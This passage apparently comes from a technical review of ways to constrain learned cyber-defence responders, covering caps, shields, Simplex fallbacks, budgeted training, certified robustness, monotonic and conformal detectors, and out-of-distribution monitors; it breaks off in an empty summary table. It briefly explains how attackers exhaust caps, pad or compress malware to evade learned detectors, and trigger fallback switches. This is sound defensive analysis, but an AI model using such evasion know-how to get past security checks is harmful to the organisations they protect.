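Vendors decide what to disclose. Microsoft's notices usually give the cause in one sentence and the extent as "some users", and a phrase such as "anti-spam service" can cover both learned components and written rules. A learned component was clearly at fault in two of the nine cases above, but we can infer little from this about how often learned components fail compared with written rules, because nobody has published how many of each are in use or how many decisions they make.

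The record also over-represents errors that affect many customers at once, because these produce enough complaints to force an explanation. Suppose a detector wrongly locks one account a week at each of 10,000 companies. It would lock people out about 520,000 times a year, but each company would see only an occasional nuisance and might never report it. A learned tool that isolates the wrong machine might also go unreported, since the organisation concerned would have little reason to publicise the mistake. None of the nine cases is of that kind, but this is not evidence that such mistakes are rare.

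Successes are even harder to count. When a filter correctly stops a malicious message, usually nobody notices, and nobody can be sure what the message would have done. Vendors publish selected successes, such as Microsoft's account of the attack on QNET, but comparing a vendor's best cases with its worst incidents does not show its typical performance.

An error rate needs a denominator, and these reports don't share one. Some count addresses, others count computers or users, and most give no count. If Microsoft's service checked 10 million different addresses in the week when it wrongly flagged 6,000, the wrongly flagged addresses were 0.06 per cent of the total. If it checked a billion, they were 0.0006 per cent. Neither percentage would show how many people were unable to open a link they needed, because one address may appear in far more messages than another.

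An organisation can collect better figures for its own network by recording every automatic action and whether staff later reverse it. These figures would probably still understate the errors, because some people who are wrongly blocked will get round the block without reporting it.

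## Limits placed around the learned component

An organisation that cannot predict a responder's decisions can still limit their effects. Ordinary code between the responder and the network can block some actions, count others, and undo actions after a while. More complex methods check each action against a model of the network or hand control to a simpler program. Engineers can set these external limits without knowing how the component works, and the limits hold even when its decisions are bad. Engineers can also build limits into the component itself, by constraining its training or detecting unfamiliar inputs.

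### Permissions, caps and expiry

The most basic limit is a list of permitted actions and targets. A short program checks each order from the responder against the list and discards any that it doesn't permit. Microsoft's restriction of automatic isolation to workstations is an example. Narrow credentials enforce the same limit again. If the responder's account has no right to disable administrator accounts, an order to disable one will fail even if the list contains a mistake or an intruder has taken over the responder.

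A responder limited to permitted actions can still take one too often. A cap limits how many actions can be in force at once, or how many can start within an hour. Automatic expiry ends each action after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. Rollback returns a setting to its earlier value, so it requires a record of that value that the responder cannot alter.

Suppose a responder defends 40 machines, and a separate program lets it isolate at most 4 at once and ends each isolation after 15 minutes. In an hour, isolation can remove at most 4 × 60 = 240 of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 machine-minutes of connection, or 10 per cent. This limit holds however wrong the responder's policy is, even if it picks machines at random or an attacker controls it, provided that the responder cannot change the separate program.

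The 10 per cent limit comes entirely from the cap. Expiry helps when the responder crashes or staff switch it off, because the isolated machines then reconnect automatically, with a further loss of at most 4 × 15 = 60 machine-minutes. It does little to protect any one user, since the policy can isolate the same laptop again as soon as it returns. A rule against isolating a machine within 45 minutes of its release would limit each user's loss to 15 minutes in any hour. Without that rule, a policy could also repeatedly cut off all 40 machines for a few seconds each, interrupting everybody's calls and file transfers while using few of the 240 machine-minutes.

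The cap is set in minutes, which are a poor measure of harm. If the four isolated machines are the login server, the file server, the server that looks up network addresses and the computer that runs the production line, the other 36 stay connected but can do very little. The owner can give important machines more weight, so that isolating one server uses up the whole allowance, or exempt them. Both options require the owner to know which machines the others depend on, and an exempt server will not be isolated automatically even if an intruder is on it.

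An attacker can also use up the allowance. Four laptops that convincingly appear infected will fill it, and 16 false isolations an hour will keep it full. The real intrusion, on a fifth machine, then gets no automatic response. The responder could make room by releasing the machine with the weakest evidence of infection, but the attacker would then only need to make the false intrusions look worse than the real one. Alerting staff whenever the allowance fills is probably better, but it works only if someone is on duty.

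Caps and expiry also block or reverse correct decisions. If ransomware reaches 12 machines within a minute, a cap of 4 leaves 8 connected. If nobody examines an isolated machine within 15 minutes, expiry reconnects it with the intruder still inside. The right settings therefore depend on how quickly staff can respond and whether large outbreaks or false alarms do more damage in that organisation.

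A cap on how fast new files spread would have limited the CrowdStrike outage. If CrowdStrike had first sent its file to 1 per cent of the computers it eventually crashed and then waited two hours, longer than it took to withdraw the file, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A cap on isolations would not have helped, because no responder isolated anything, and neither would an expiry timer, because a crashed computer could not have run one. Slow distribution also delays protection, which is why Cloudflare updates its model's input file so often.

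### Shields

A cap applies regardless of what an action leads to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more selective limit called a shield, a separate checker that blocks any action that could lead to a violation of a stated safety condition.

The designer writes down the condition, stating what must never happen, and a simplified model of how the surroundings can react to each action. A program then treats the problem as a game between the responder and its surroundings. It first marks every state that breaks the condition as lost. It then marks every state from which the surroundings can bring about a lost state whatever the responder does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states are all those from which the responder can always keep the condition. In operation, the shield allows an action only if every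 possible next state is one of these.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and once opened or closed, it must stay that way for three seconds. Their shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and an alarm at 100 litres would come too late to prevent an overflow.

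The same method can protect logins. Suppose an organisation has two servers, A and B, that check everyone's passwords, and the condition is that at least one stays reachable. If a server goes offline only when the responder isolates it, the safe set contains three states: both reachable, only A reachable and only B reachable. The shield lets the responder isolate either server, but then blocks it from isolating the other.

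Suppose a server can also crash, but only one at a time, and reconnecting an isolated server takes several minutes. If the responder isolates A, B may crash before A is reconnected. The safe set shrinks to the states in which neither server is isolated, so the shield blocks every isolation of an authentication server, even when an intruder is on it. With a third server, the shield could allow one isolation at a time, because a crash would still leave one server running. The owner can work out before any attack that automatic isolation of these servers requires a third one.

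A shield can give the responder a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the responder's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works with a responder that somebody else has already trained. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that in this arrangement the shield must stay in place after training, because the responder may still choose unsafe actions that the shield has always corrected.

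The guarantee holds however the responder learned, even if it learned nothing useful, but it covers only the stated condition. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) computed shields for a model network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. They required that the attacker never hold or destroy the database and the backup at the same time, and that at least three machines stay active. They found that a safe defence existed for this network and for all four variations they studied.

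They then had an attacker and a defender learn by playing against each other within the shield's limits. In one variant, an average of 80.7 per cent of the machines were free of the attacker and in normal service. In another, which had looked almost the same in the formal analysis, the average was 22.7 per cent. The safety condition held throughout in both variants, but it allows the attacker to keep the database indefinitely as long as the backup is safe.

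The number of possible states is another difficulty. Each machine in this network has five possible statuses, and the complete game has 150,000 states. Every further machine multiplies that number by at least five. With 40 machines, the statuses alone could combine in about 9 × 10²⁷ ways, far too many for a computer to list. Designers therefore have to leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the condition, as the two-server example leaves out every other machine. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the amount of computation needed to produce a shield depends on this simplified version, not on the full system.

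If accidents can always happen, requiring zero risk may rule out every useful action. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can allow actions whose calculated risk stays below a threshold. In a simple grid world with slippery floors, thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent prevented most but not all violations. Against an opponent, the same study used a threshold of zero and assumed the opponent would behave in the worst possible way. This approach is sounder for cyber defence, because an attacker may deliberately cause an event that is unlikely under the model.

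### The Simplex architecture

A shield rejects individual actions but leaves the learned component in control, whereas the Simplex architecture takes control away from it. Crenshaw (2008) dates the design to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is slow but proven correct, and the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program has a time limit and may rearrange the items but not change them. A simple check then tests whether its output is in order. If the fast program runs out of time or fails the check, the slow program does the sorting, so the combination always sorts correctly, however bad the fast program is.

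A control system often has no way to check whether a command is correct, so the Simplex architecture checks whether the system could recover from it. A monitor watches the complex controller, which may be learned, and switches to a simple, verified controller when a set condition is met. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable state as one from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The monitor has to switch before the system leaves the set of recoverable states. A common method is to keep a margin from the edge of that set as large as the furthest the system could move before the next check.

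Suppose a fixed playbook can contain an outbreak of up to 10 machines, and the infection reaches at most 2 new machines a minute. A monitor that checks once a minute must hand control to the playbook as soon as it counts more than 8 infected machines. The limit of 2 a minute is hard to guarantee. Inertia limits how quickly an aircraft can change course, but an attacker who has quietly prepared 20 machines can activate them all at once. The monitor can also count only the infections that a detector has found.

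Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the much older and simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one could handle.

According to Sha, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have planned for. The first requirement is harder to meet when an intruder causes the fault. If the responder and its monitor run on the same server, someone who breaks into the responder may be able to switch off the monitor as well, so the two need separate machines and credentials.

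Simplex designs have worked well in tests on physical systems. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports experiments on a realistic model of a microgrid, a small local electricity network. The safety properties held even when an attacker manipulated the controlling neural network's inputs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback controller. In its case study, groups of F-16 aircraft provably avoided collisions although their neural controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. But nobody has equations for an office network under attack comparable to those engineers use to describe electricity and flight.

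Designers must also decide when the learned component gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes that in the traditional design, the simple controller stays in charge forever after a switch. An attacker who triggered the switch once could therefore disable the learned responder until somebody reset it. The paper adds a way to switch back and to retrain the learned controller after a failure. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the system is safe and stable. On a network, returning control would force the attacker to trigger the switch repeatedly, which is harder to do unnoticed.

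### When acting and waiting both do harm

Simplex needs a safe fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up, which is almost always better than carrying on when a crash is seconds away.

Cyber defence seldom has a safe fallback. Suppose an alarm indicates that an intruder may be on a hospital's patient-records server. Disconnecting the server would cut doctors off from the records, but waiting may give the intruder time to encrypt them.

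The better choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. If disconnecting the server does £5,000 of harm and leaving an intruder on it does £500,000, disconnection does less harm on average when the alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. At the base rate in the earlier company example, the two options would do about the same harm on average. That rate depends on the attackers, so the better fallback could change from month to month.

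Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that a system should always be in a safe configuration or moving safely to either another one or a fail-safe state, in which it loses some function but keeps people safe. They list how and when to enter that state as a challenge engineers still have to solve. They also warn that too many safety constraints might reduce overall safety, because they can block an action that would have prevented harm.

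Partial measures can reduce both kinds of harm. The hospital's fallback could cut the server's internet connections, block large outgoing transfers and save a copy of the records, while still letting the ward computers read them. It would then call the analyst on duty. An intruder could still damage the live records, and the doctors might lose some functions, but neither outcome would be as bad as under the simpler choices. The hospital could choose a harsher fallback for a server that holds only old invoices.

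The harm also depends on how long the fallback lasts. A measure that is acceptable for ten minutes in the afternoon may be dangerous if it starts at midnight and the first analyst arrives at eight. An organisation without night staff therefore needs a milder fallback, or a separate one for the night, unless it can call someone in quickly.

### Limits learned from data

People wrote the limits in all of these methods, but *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) presents C-MADF, a system that learns some of its own limits. A program uses past sensor records to build a causal model, a map of which kinds of event cause which others. It then combines this model with a written list of the stages of an investigation, from first alert to containment, to produce a roadmap that permits a step only if the evidence it depends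 on is already there.

The responder has 18 possible actions, and at each stage it can choose only those that the roadmap permits. For example, it cannot go straight from an alert to declaring a threat dealt with. If the program cannot determine whether a step is valid, the roadmap does not forbid the step, but the decision may go to a person.

Two learned policies then choose among the permitted actions. One is rewarded mainly for stopping threats, and the other for opposing disruptive actions that lack evidence. If the two disagree too strongly, or if the system's score for a decision is too low, a person decides instead. The score combines how clear the explanation is, how much similar experience the system has, and how confident it is in the action.

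Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on CICIoT2023, a public collection of harmless and malicious traffic from smart devices in a laboratory. They kept all records from each scenario together so that near-copies could not appear in both the training and the test data. They tuned three published detectors on the same data and averaged all results over three random seeds.

| System | Precision | Share of attacks caught | False positive rate |
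|---|---|---|---|
| Complete C-MADF | 99.7% | 96.1% | 1.8% |
| Without the causal model | 90.3% | 95.9% | 59.4% |
| Without the cautious policy | 96.3% | 96.3% | 21.2% |
| Without the threat-stopping policy | 95.7% | 97.2% | 25.1% |
| Three published detectors | 97.9–98.5% | 90.5–94.1% | 8.4–11.2% |

Without the causal model as a limit, the two policies still caught almost the same share of attacks but flagged more than half of the harmless records. On this dataset, the causal model did much more to prevent false alarms than either policy did.

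The test is weaker evidence about enforcement, because it scored verdicts on recorded traffic and took no action on a live network. The precision is also much higher than a company could expect. The figures in the table imply that about 85 per cent of the test records were attacks. If C-MADF judged the earlier company's 10 million daily events with the same error rates, it would raise about 96 correct alarms and 180,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 0.05 per cent. Referring doubtful cases to a person might remove many false alarms, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how many cases would be referred.

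One proposed limit is a cap on the number of cases each analyst receives in a given period, with less urgent cases held for later review. An attacker who can produce doubtful cases could still use up this allowance, and it is also uncertain how well analysts judge the cases they receive.

The paper's mathematical guarantees are modest. If each step has a probability of at most ρ of following a false causal link, then an investigation of T steps contains at most ρT such steps on average. With ρ at 1 per cent and 20 steps per incident, that is at most one bad step in every five incidents. Nobody can measure ρ directly on a real network, because that would require knowing the true causes. A second guarantee is that requiring extra approval before a disruptive action cannot increase the number of wrongful ones. This is true of any approval step, since it can only remove actions, and the guarantee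 does not show how many real attacks would go uncontained. Zhang and colleagues accept that one benchmark is not enough and do not claim that the system is ready for use.

### When the model is wrong or the state is hidden

C-MADF's guarantees assume that its causal model contains few errors, that at least one source of sensor data is trustworthy and that the attacker has not broken into the system itself. Shields and Simplex also need accurate information about the current state and a model that is right about whatever matters to safety. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the same point about quick switching checks in Simplex, whose guarantees depend on how accurate the underlying calculations are.

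These assumptions can easily fail. Suppose the two authentication servers connect to the network through the same switch, and the designer left the switch out of the model to keep it small. The shield will let the responder shut down the switch, which cuts off both servers at once, even though the proof is still valid for the network as modelled.

Hsain and Almuhammadi's example network contains a realistic mistake, a forgotten remote-access link from the gateway directly to the workstation. Their model includes the link, so their shield allows for it. An owner who had forgotten the link would have computed the shield for a network in which the attacker must take over the web server first. That shield could permit an action that relies on a warning the owner would never receive. Such gaps are probably common, given the trouble with equipment records that Wolk and colleagues noted.

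In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the responder automatically wins the game if the surroundings do something the model rules out. This is reasonable for the proof, which covers only surroundings that fit the model. But in operation, the shield permits every action after such an event unless the designer adds a rule for this case.

The state the shield relies on can be wrong even if its model is right. Server B may still answer a connection test after its login program has frozen, and the shield will then let the responder isolate A. A test that logs in would catch this fault. Another problem arises if one responder requests the isolation of A at the same moment as another requests the isolation of B. The shield approves both requests because both servers are still reachable. To prevent this, it has to handle requests one at a time and wait for each result before checking the next.

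Hidden intruders are a harder problem. Hsain and Almuhammadi's game has a separate status for machines that the attacker secretly controls, but their method assumes that both players see the complete state. The shield therefore acts on information that a real defender would lack. A more cautious shield could allow only actions that are safe in every state that fits the sensor data, but if any machine might be secretly compromised, very few actions may be left.

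Owners can partly test the shield's model before relying on it. The model predicts which states can follow each action, so engineers can compare its predictions with what happens when staff carry out the same actions by hand. This would reveal actions that have no effect, like the filtering rules that Frydman and colleagues' agents put on devices the attack never crossed. During operation, a runtime monitor can continue the comparison, stopping the responder and calling a person after any mismatch. The comparison will not reveal a gap that only an attacker would think of using.

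Caps need much less information than shields do. The program that enforces a cap only has to know how many isolations are in force, so a cap around a shielded responder still works if the shield's model is wrong. But a cap can't replace a shield, because it doesn't restrict which machines the responder isolates. In the network of 40 machines, a responder could isolate both authentication servers and use only half of its allowance.

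## Limits built into the learned component

A cap or a shield can stop a bad action, but it doesn't improve the responder's next choice. Engineers can also work on the learned component itself by training it to stay within a budget, proving properties of its verdicts, letting it decline doubtful cases, or adjusting its choices while it runs. Several of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, but each guarantee depends on a condition that a changing network or an attacker can break.

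### Training with a budget

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer who wants few outages has to guess how heavily to penalise them. As the earlier example showed, penalties of 90 and 110 points can lead to opposite policies. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm separate from the reward. It looks for the policy that

maximises E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

where R is the total reward in an episode (one game or incident), C is the total cost, such as the number of outages the responder causes, and d is the budget. E stands for the average over many episodes. The designer chooses d, and the training algorithm works out the penalty. A common method rewards the responder with R − λC and adjusts λ as training goes on. If the average cost was above d in the latest batch of episodes, λ rises, and if it was below d, λ falls, though never below zero.

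The budget limits only the average across episodes. If d is one outage per episode, a policy can cause 100 outages in at most 1 per cent of episodes, and only if it causes none in the others. A hospital could still be badly harmed by losing 100 machines in one night, even if it had no outages on the other 99.

A designer can instead limit the worst episodes using conditional value at risk, which here is the average number of outages in the worst 1 per cent of episodes, or whatever share the designer chooses. The policy in this example averages 100 outages in the worst 1 per cent and 20 in the worst 5 per cent, so a limit of five on either average would rule it out. Learning to meet such a limit is harder because only 10 of every 1,000 training episodes fall in the worst 1 per cent.

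*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) tested budgets for defensive actions in CAGE 4, the contest with five defenders. The budgets for each 500-turn game were 50 restores, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 changes to traffic rules. Every responder trained on reward alone exceeded the restore budget in every game, averaging between 311 and 430 restores. Adding the budgets to one of these designs cut its average from 355 restores to 15.5, and that design then exceeded the restore budget in 0.3 per cent of games.

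A more elaborate design, which also estimated the risk of very bad episodes, averaged 48.2 restores per game, within the budget of 50, but exceeded the budget in 13.8 per cent of games. An owner who looked only at the average would have thought it compliant.

Silva claims no formal guarantee, because the mathematical theory does not extend to neural networks. The more cautious responder also had a fallback for when its budget ran out, so its results cannot be attributed to training alone. A hard cap of 50 restores would have prevented every violation. Training may still help, because a responder that has learned to ration its restores is less likely to use them all up early. A responder can meet any budget by doing nothing, so the owner also has to check how well it stops attacks. Hand-written rules did better in the contest, where the best written entry scored −113 and the best learned entry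 −193. Silva attributes the difference partly to the written rules' selective use of restores.

Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, offers a firmer guarantee. A program first checks a simplified model of the task for plans that meet strict safety requirements, and the agents then learn only within those plans. As with a shield, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate about whatever affects safety. Riley's three case studies involve navigation, such as patrolling an area while avoiding radiation, so they don't show whether anyone could build an accurate enough model of an office network.

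### Proofs about small changes

For detectors, the best-known guarantee is certified robustness, a proof that no change of a stated kind to a particular input can alter the verdict. The simplest case is a detector that multiplies each measurement of a file by a weight and adds up the results. If each measurement can change by at most 0.1 and the sizes of the weights add up to 8, the score can move by at most 0.8. A file that scores 1.5 above the threshold will therefore still be classified as malicious after any such change, but a file that scores only 0.5 above it may not be.

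A verification program can feed a neural network ranges instead of single numbers and work out the range of possible outputs, layer by layer. These ranges are often too wide. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges will conclude that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that an attacker can change the verdict. More exact methods need much more computing time on large networks.

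Each certificate covers one file and its close variants. It proves only that the detector gives them all the same verdict, not that the verdict is correct. A malicious file that the detector missed can also have a certificate, and the detector will then miss every variant the certificate covers.

A bigger difficulty is that attackers can make large changes to a file as long as the program still works. Suppose a certificate covers every way of altering up to 100 bytes of a file. Most of those alterations would break the program, so they would be useless to an attacker. But the certificate doesn't cover adding 5,000 bytes of text that never run to the end of the file, which would leave the program working. Skylight's researchers beat Cylance's product by adding text in much this way. An attacker can also compress the program and add a short routine that unpacks it, which changes nearly every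 byte but leaves the behaviour the same.

### Monotonic malware detectors

A monotonic detector can guard against additions of any size because its malice score cannot fall when a file gains features. In symbols, f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x′ has all the features of x and possibly others. One way to build such a detector is to forbid negative weights during training.

Suppose an ordinary detector gives a program 4 points for encrypting the user's files and 3 points for reading saved passwords, and subtracts 5 for containing text from a popular game. It flags any program that scores 5 or more. A malicious program with the first two features scores 7, but its author can lower the score to 2 by adding the game's text. A monotonic detector cannot give the text a negative weight, so the program still scores at least 7 however much of that text its author adds.

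This guarantee holds only if the attacker can do nothing but add features. Compressing the encryption code to hide it removes a feature and may lower the score. The engineers must also choose features that additions cannot reduce. The encrypted share of a file would be a poor choice. If 400 of a file's 500 kilobytes are encrypted, the share is 80 per cent, but adding 1,500 kilobytes of plain text reduces it to 20 per cent.

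A monotonic detector also cannot use any evidence that something is harmless. This can help when the evidence is misleading. A monotonic version of the Android detector that Arp and colleagues tested could not have treated the address of Google's store as a sign of a harmless app. But it also could not have used better evidence, such as a valid digital signature from a known company, unless a separate written rule checked for it.

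For enforcement, the worse problem with a monotonic detector is that nothing in a file can outweigh a suspicious feature. This makes the detector harder to evade by adding material, but may also make it easier to trick into blocking a harmless program. Someone can add suspicious features to the program, and its ordinary contents will not bring the score back down.

### Declining to decide

A detector can abstain on some files. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when it should, and it comes with a guarantee about how often the correct label is left out of the set of labels it predicts.

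Engineers start with, say, 99 labelled files that the detector did not train on. They give each file a strangeness score, such as one minus the probability that the detector assigned to the correct label, and take the 95th smallest score as the cutoff. For a new file, the system calculates the score under each label, "malicious" and "benign", and keeps any label whose score is no higher than the cutoff. If only "malicious" is left, the system may act. If both labels are left, or neither, it passes the file to a person.

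In general, with n labelled files and an allowed error rate of α, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The labels kept include the true one with probability at least 1 − α, or 95 per cent in this example. The proof assumes that the new file is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order in which the files might have arrived is equally likely. The new file's score is then equally likely to take any of 100 positions, and in 95 of them it is no higher than the cutoff. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, though a poor detector will keep both labels more often.

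The guarantee covers all events together, which makes it weak when attacks are rare. In the example of 100 attack events among 10 million a day, a system could wrongly rule out "malicious" for every attack and still be right 99.999 per cent of the time. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate cutoff for each label. With both error rates at 5 per cent, the system would wrongly rule out "malicious" for at most about 5 of the 100 attack events on average, but it could wrongly rule out "harmless" for up to 500,000 harmless events a day.

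To match the 11 false alarms a day in the earlier calculation, the company would have to lower the error rate for harmless events to about 1.1 in a million. The formula then requires about 900,000 events that somebody has confirmed as harmless. With fewer, the system could never rule out "harmless", so it would never act.

Exchangeability fails when the network changes. Engineers can recalculate the cutoff from recent files, but reliable labels for malware may take about a year to arrive. An adaptive attacker also violates the assumption. Someone with a copy of the detector can try many versions of a malicious file and send only one that looks harmless to it. That file's score does not fall in a random position, so the 95 per cent figure no longer applies. Caution is warranted even without such an attacker, because the 2025 comparison of ways to recognise doubtful malware verdicts found that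 good offline results did not always last.

### Behaviour trees with learned parts

Engineers can also split a responder into small parts, specify the order in which they run and use learning for only some of them. One way to do this is with a behaviour tree, a branching plan that a program runs from the top on every turn. Each part reports success, failure or "still running". A "sequence" runs its parts in order until one fails, and a "fallback" tries its parts until one succeeds.

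Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a behaviour tree for CAGE 2. On each turn, a small neural network first judges from the last five observations whether the attacker has changed strategy. The tree then selects the policy trained against that type of attacker. The policy chooses whether to gather information, set a decoy or clean a machine, and a separate branch of the tree carries out the choice.

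The tree was tested against an attacker that begins as the exploring Meander and switches to the more direct BLine somewhere between turns 10 and 30. It scored −19.56 on average, while the contest-winning design, which identifies its attacker only at the start, scored −32.03. A version of the tree that received notice of the switch from the simulator scored −17.84, so relying on the neural network's guesses lowered the score only slightly. When the attacker kept to one strategy, the tree did slightly worse than the winning design.

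The improvement came from switching policies, which a program without a tree could also do. The tree itself lets an operator read the order of the checks in advance and see afterwards which branch ran. Its designers also reduced the 145 possible actions to 52, so it can never wipe the three ordinary machines in the operational section. But a learned policy still selects whether to wipe the operational server, and the tree doesn't guarantee a good choice.

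### Monitors for unfamiliar situations

A tree can also include a monitor that checks whether the present situation resembles the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2025) compare one turn at a time, where a turn consists of what the responder observed, what it did and what it observed next. They recorded a million turns against each of the two scripted attackers. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm if the latest turn matches none in the recordings. A stricter setting also raises an alarm for turns that were rare in the recordings.

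The false-alarm test consisted of 1,000 games against each familiar attacker. At the most lenient setting, the monitor raised an alarm in 15 games against Meander and 1 against BLine. With the threshold at 1 in 100,000, it raised an alarm in all 1,000 games against Meander and 782 against BLine. If the threshold refers to a share of all recorded turns, this setting flags anything recorded fewer than ten times, and a game of 100 turns will usually include something that rare. Even the lenient setting produced at least 15 false alarms in 100,000 turns against Meander, or about one every five days at one turn a minute.

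Samaddar and colleagues report that when the attacker changed from Meander to BLine, the monitor raised an alarm on the next turn, though they give no detection rate. The tree then restored the affected machine and changed policy, and few unfamiliar turns followed. Without the restore, the responder kept meeting unfamiliar situations even under the right policy. When the responder had no policy for the new attacker, alarms became much more frequent.

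The researchers say they aim to pass unfamiliar situations to human experts, but the tree they tested restores a machine instead, so a false alarm could wipe a healthy machine. On a real network, it would often be safer to pause the responder and call an analyst, if one is on duty.

Exact matching works in CAGE 2 because the responder sees only 52 bits and few combinations ever occur. A real network produces thousands of changing measurements, so almost every observation would be new. A monitor there would have to judge how similar two situations are, and choosing the threshold for similarity would again trade missed attacks against false alarms. A monitor can also miss an attacker who sets off no alerts, because an uneventful turn looks familiar.

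*Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Neema and colleagues, 2026) extends the tree with neural networks that infer the attacker's last action. The networks identified the right target machine 95 per cent of the time against BLine, 78 per cent against Meander and 84 per cent against the attacker that switches between them. They identified the right section of the computer network at least 95 per cent of the time against all three. They were trained on the simulator's record of the attacker's actual actions, which a company under attack would not have. The predictions do not yet affect the tree's actions, but if the tree isolated whichever machine the networks predicted, it would choose the wrong one more than a fifth of the time against Meander.

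Both monitoring studies used scripted attackers. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) instead trained attackers, using a behaviour tree to reward the attacker's progress rather than to limit the defender. They also gave some attackers the new abilities to flood machines with traffic and to break in by a quiet method that the defender's monitoring detects 10 per cent of the time instead of 95.

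These attackers were tested against two strong defenders that had never let the scripted attackers disrupt the operational server. Trained attackers with both new abilities disrupted it on 67 per cent of turns against one defender and 63 per cent against the other. The first defender used the contest-winning design, but a trained attacker with no new abilities still disrupted the server on 66 per cent of turns, which shows that the defender's perfect record had depended on facing scripted attackers.

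Retraining the second defender reduced the disruption from 63 per cent to zero, but made its scores against the scripted attackers slightly worse. The attackers in this test had trained against the old defender and had no chance to adapt to the new one. The result therefore shows that a defender can catch up with a known attacker, but not what would happen once the attackers adapted in turn.

### Adjusting a trained policy while it runs

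Retraining takes time, and an operator may want to change a responder's priorities during an incident. Mujtaba and colleagues tested a way to do this on the network with three added servers that the reward ignored. The trained policy, π_RL, gives each possible action a probability. A second policy, π_align, uses a written scoring rule to favour actions that protect the chosen servers. The responder picks its action from a mixture of the two,

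π = (1 − α)·π_RL + α·π_align,

where the operator sets α between 0 and 1. At 0 the trained policy has full control, and at 1 the second policy does.

The formula ensures that each action is at least α times as likely as it would be under π_align, but it cannot forbid any action. If the trained policy would always wipe a certain machine and α is 0.5, the responder still has at least a 50% chance of wiping it on each turn, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten such turns without doing so. An operator who needs to rule out an action should use a list of permissions or a shield.

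Mujtaba and colleagues also tried a switching rule, which sets α to 1 when the responder observes that an attacker has hit a protected server and to 0 otherwise. They compared it with responders retrained with the bonus described earlier. The table gives results on the smallest and largest networks for the goal that covers all three kinds of server. Damage is a weighted measure of harm to those servers, and the score is the ordinary CAGE 2 score, where zero is perfect. Games lasted 200 turns on the small network and 500 on the large one, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

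| Responder | Damage, 16 machines | Score, 16 machines | Damage, 61 machines | Score, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
| Trained policy alone (α = 0) | 0.61 | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Equal mixture (α = 0.5) | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.14 | −17,833 |
| Second policy alone (α = 1) | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −47,764 |
| Switching rule | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 |
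| Retrained with large bonus | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.61 | −2,938 |

The bonus protected the servers best on the small network but had no effect on the large one. The mixture and the switching rule reduced the damage about equally well on both networks.

But they left the rest of the large network much worse off. The switching rule scored about seven times worse than the trained policy alone, and nearly twice as badly as a defender that only watched. Mujtaba and colleagues call the rule a balanced and practical solution, which is fair for some of their tests. When the goal was confidentiality, which involves two kinds of server, the rule scored −4,332 on the large network, still far better than only watching. It also did not worsen the score on the small network when the attacker ignored the protected servers. But an operator could not assume that a setting that worked for one goal would be safe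 for another.

The paper's main measure of success, the share of turns on which the responder served the new goal, does not reveal this problem. It stayed at about 50 per cent for the equal mixture and 100 per cent for the second policy on networks of every size. This is unsurprising because the policy and the measure are based on the same scoring rule.

The switching rule also reacts a turn late, because it waits until the responder has observed the damage. The operator would know exactly when the responder changes its priorities, but an attacker who also knew the rule could deliberately hit a protected server to draw the responder away from the operational server.

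### What each method guarantees

The table brings together the guarantees, the conditions they depend on and the evidence from cyber defence.

| Method | Guarantee | Condition | Evidence in cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
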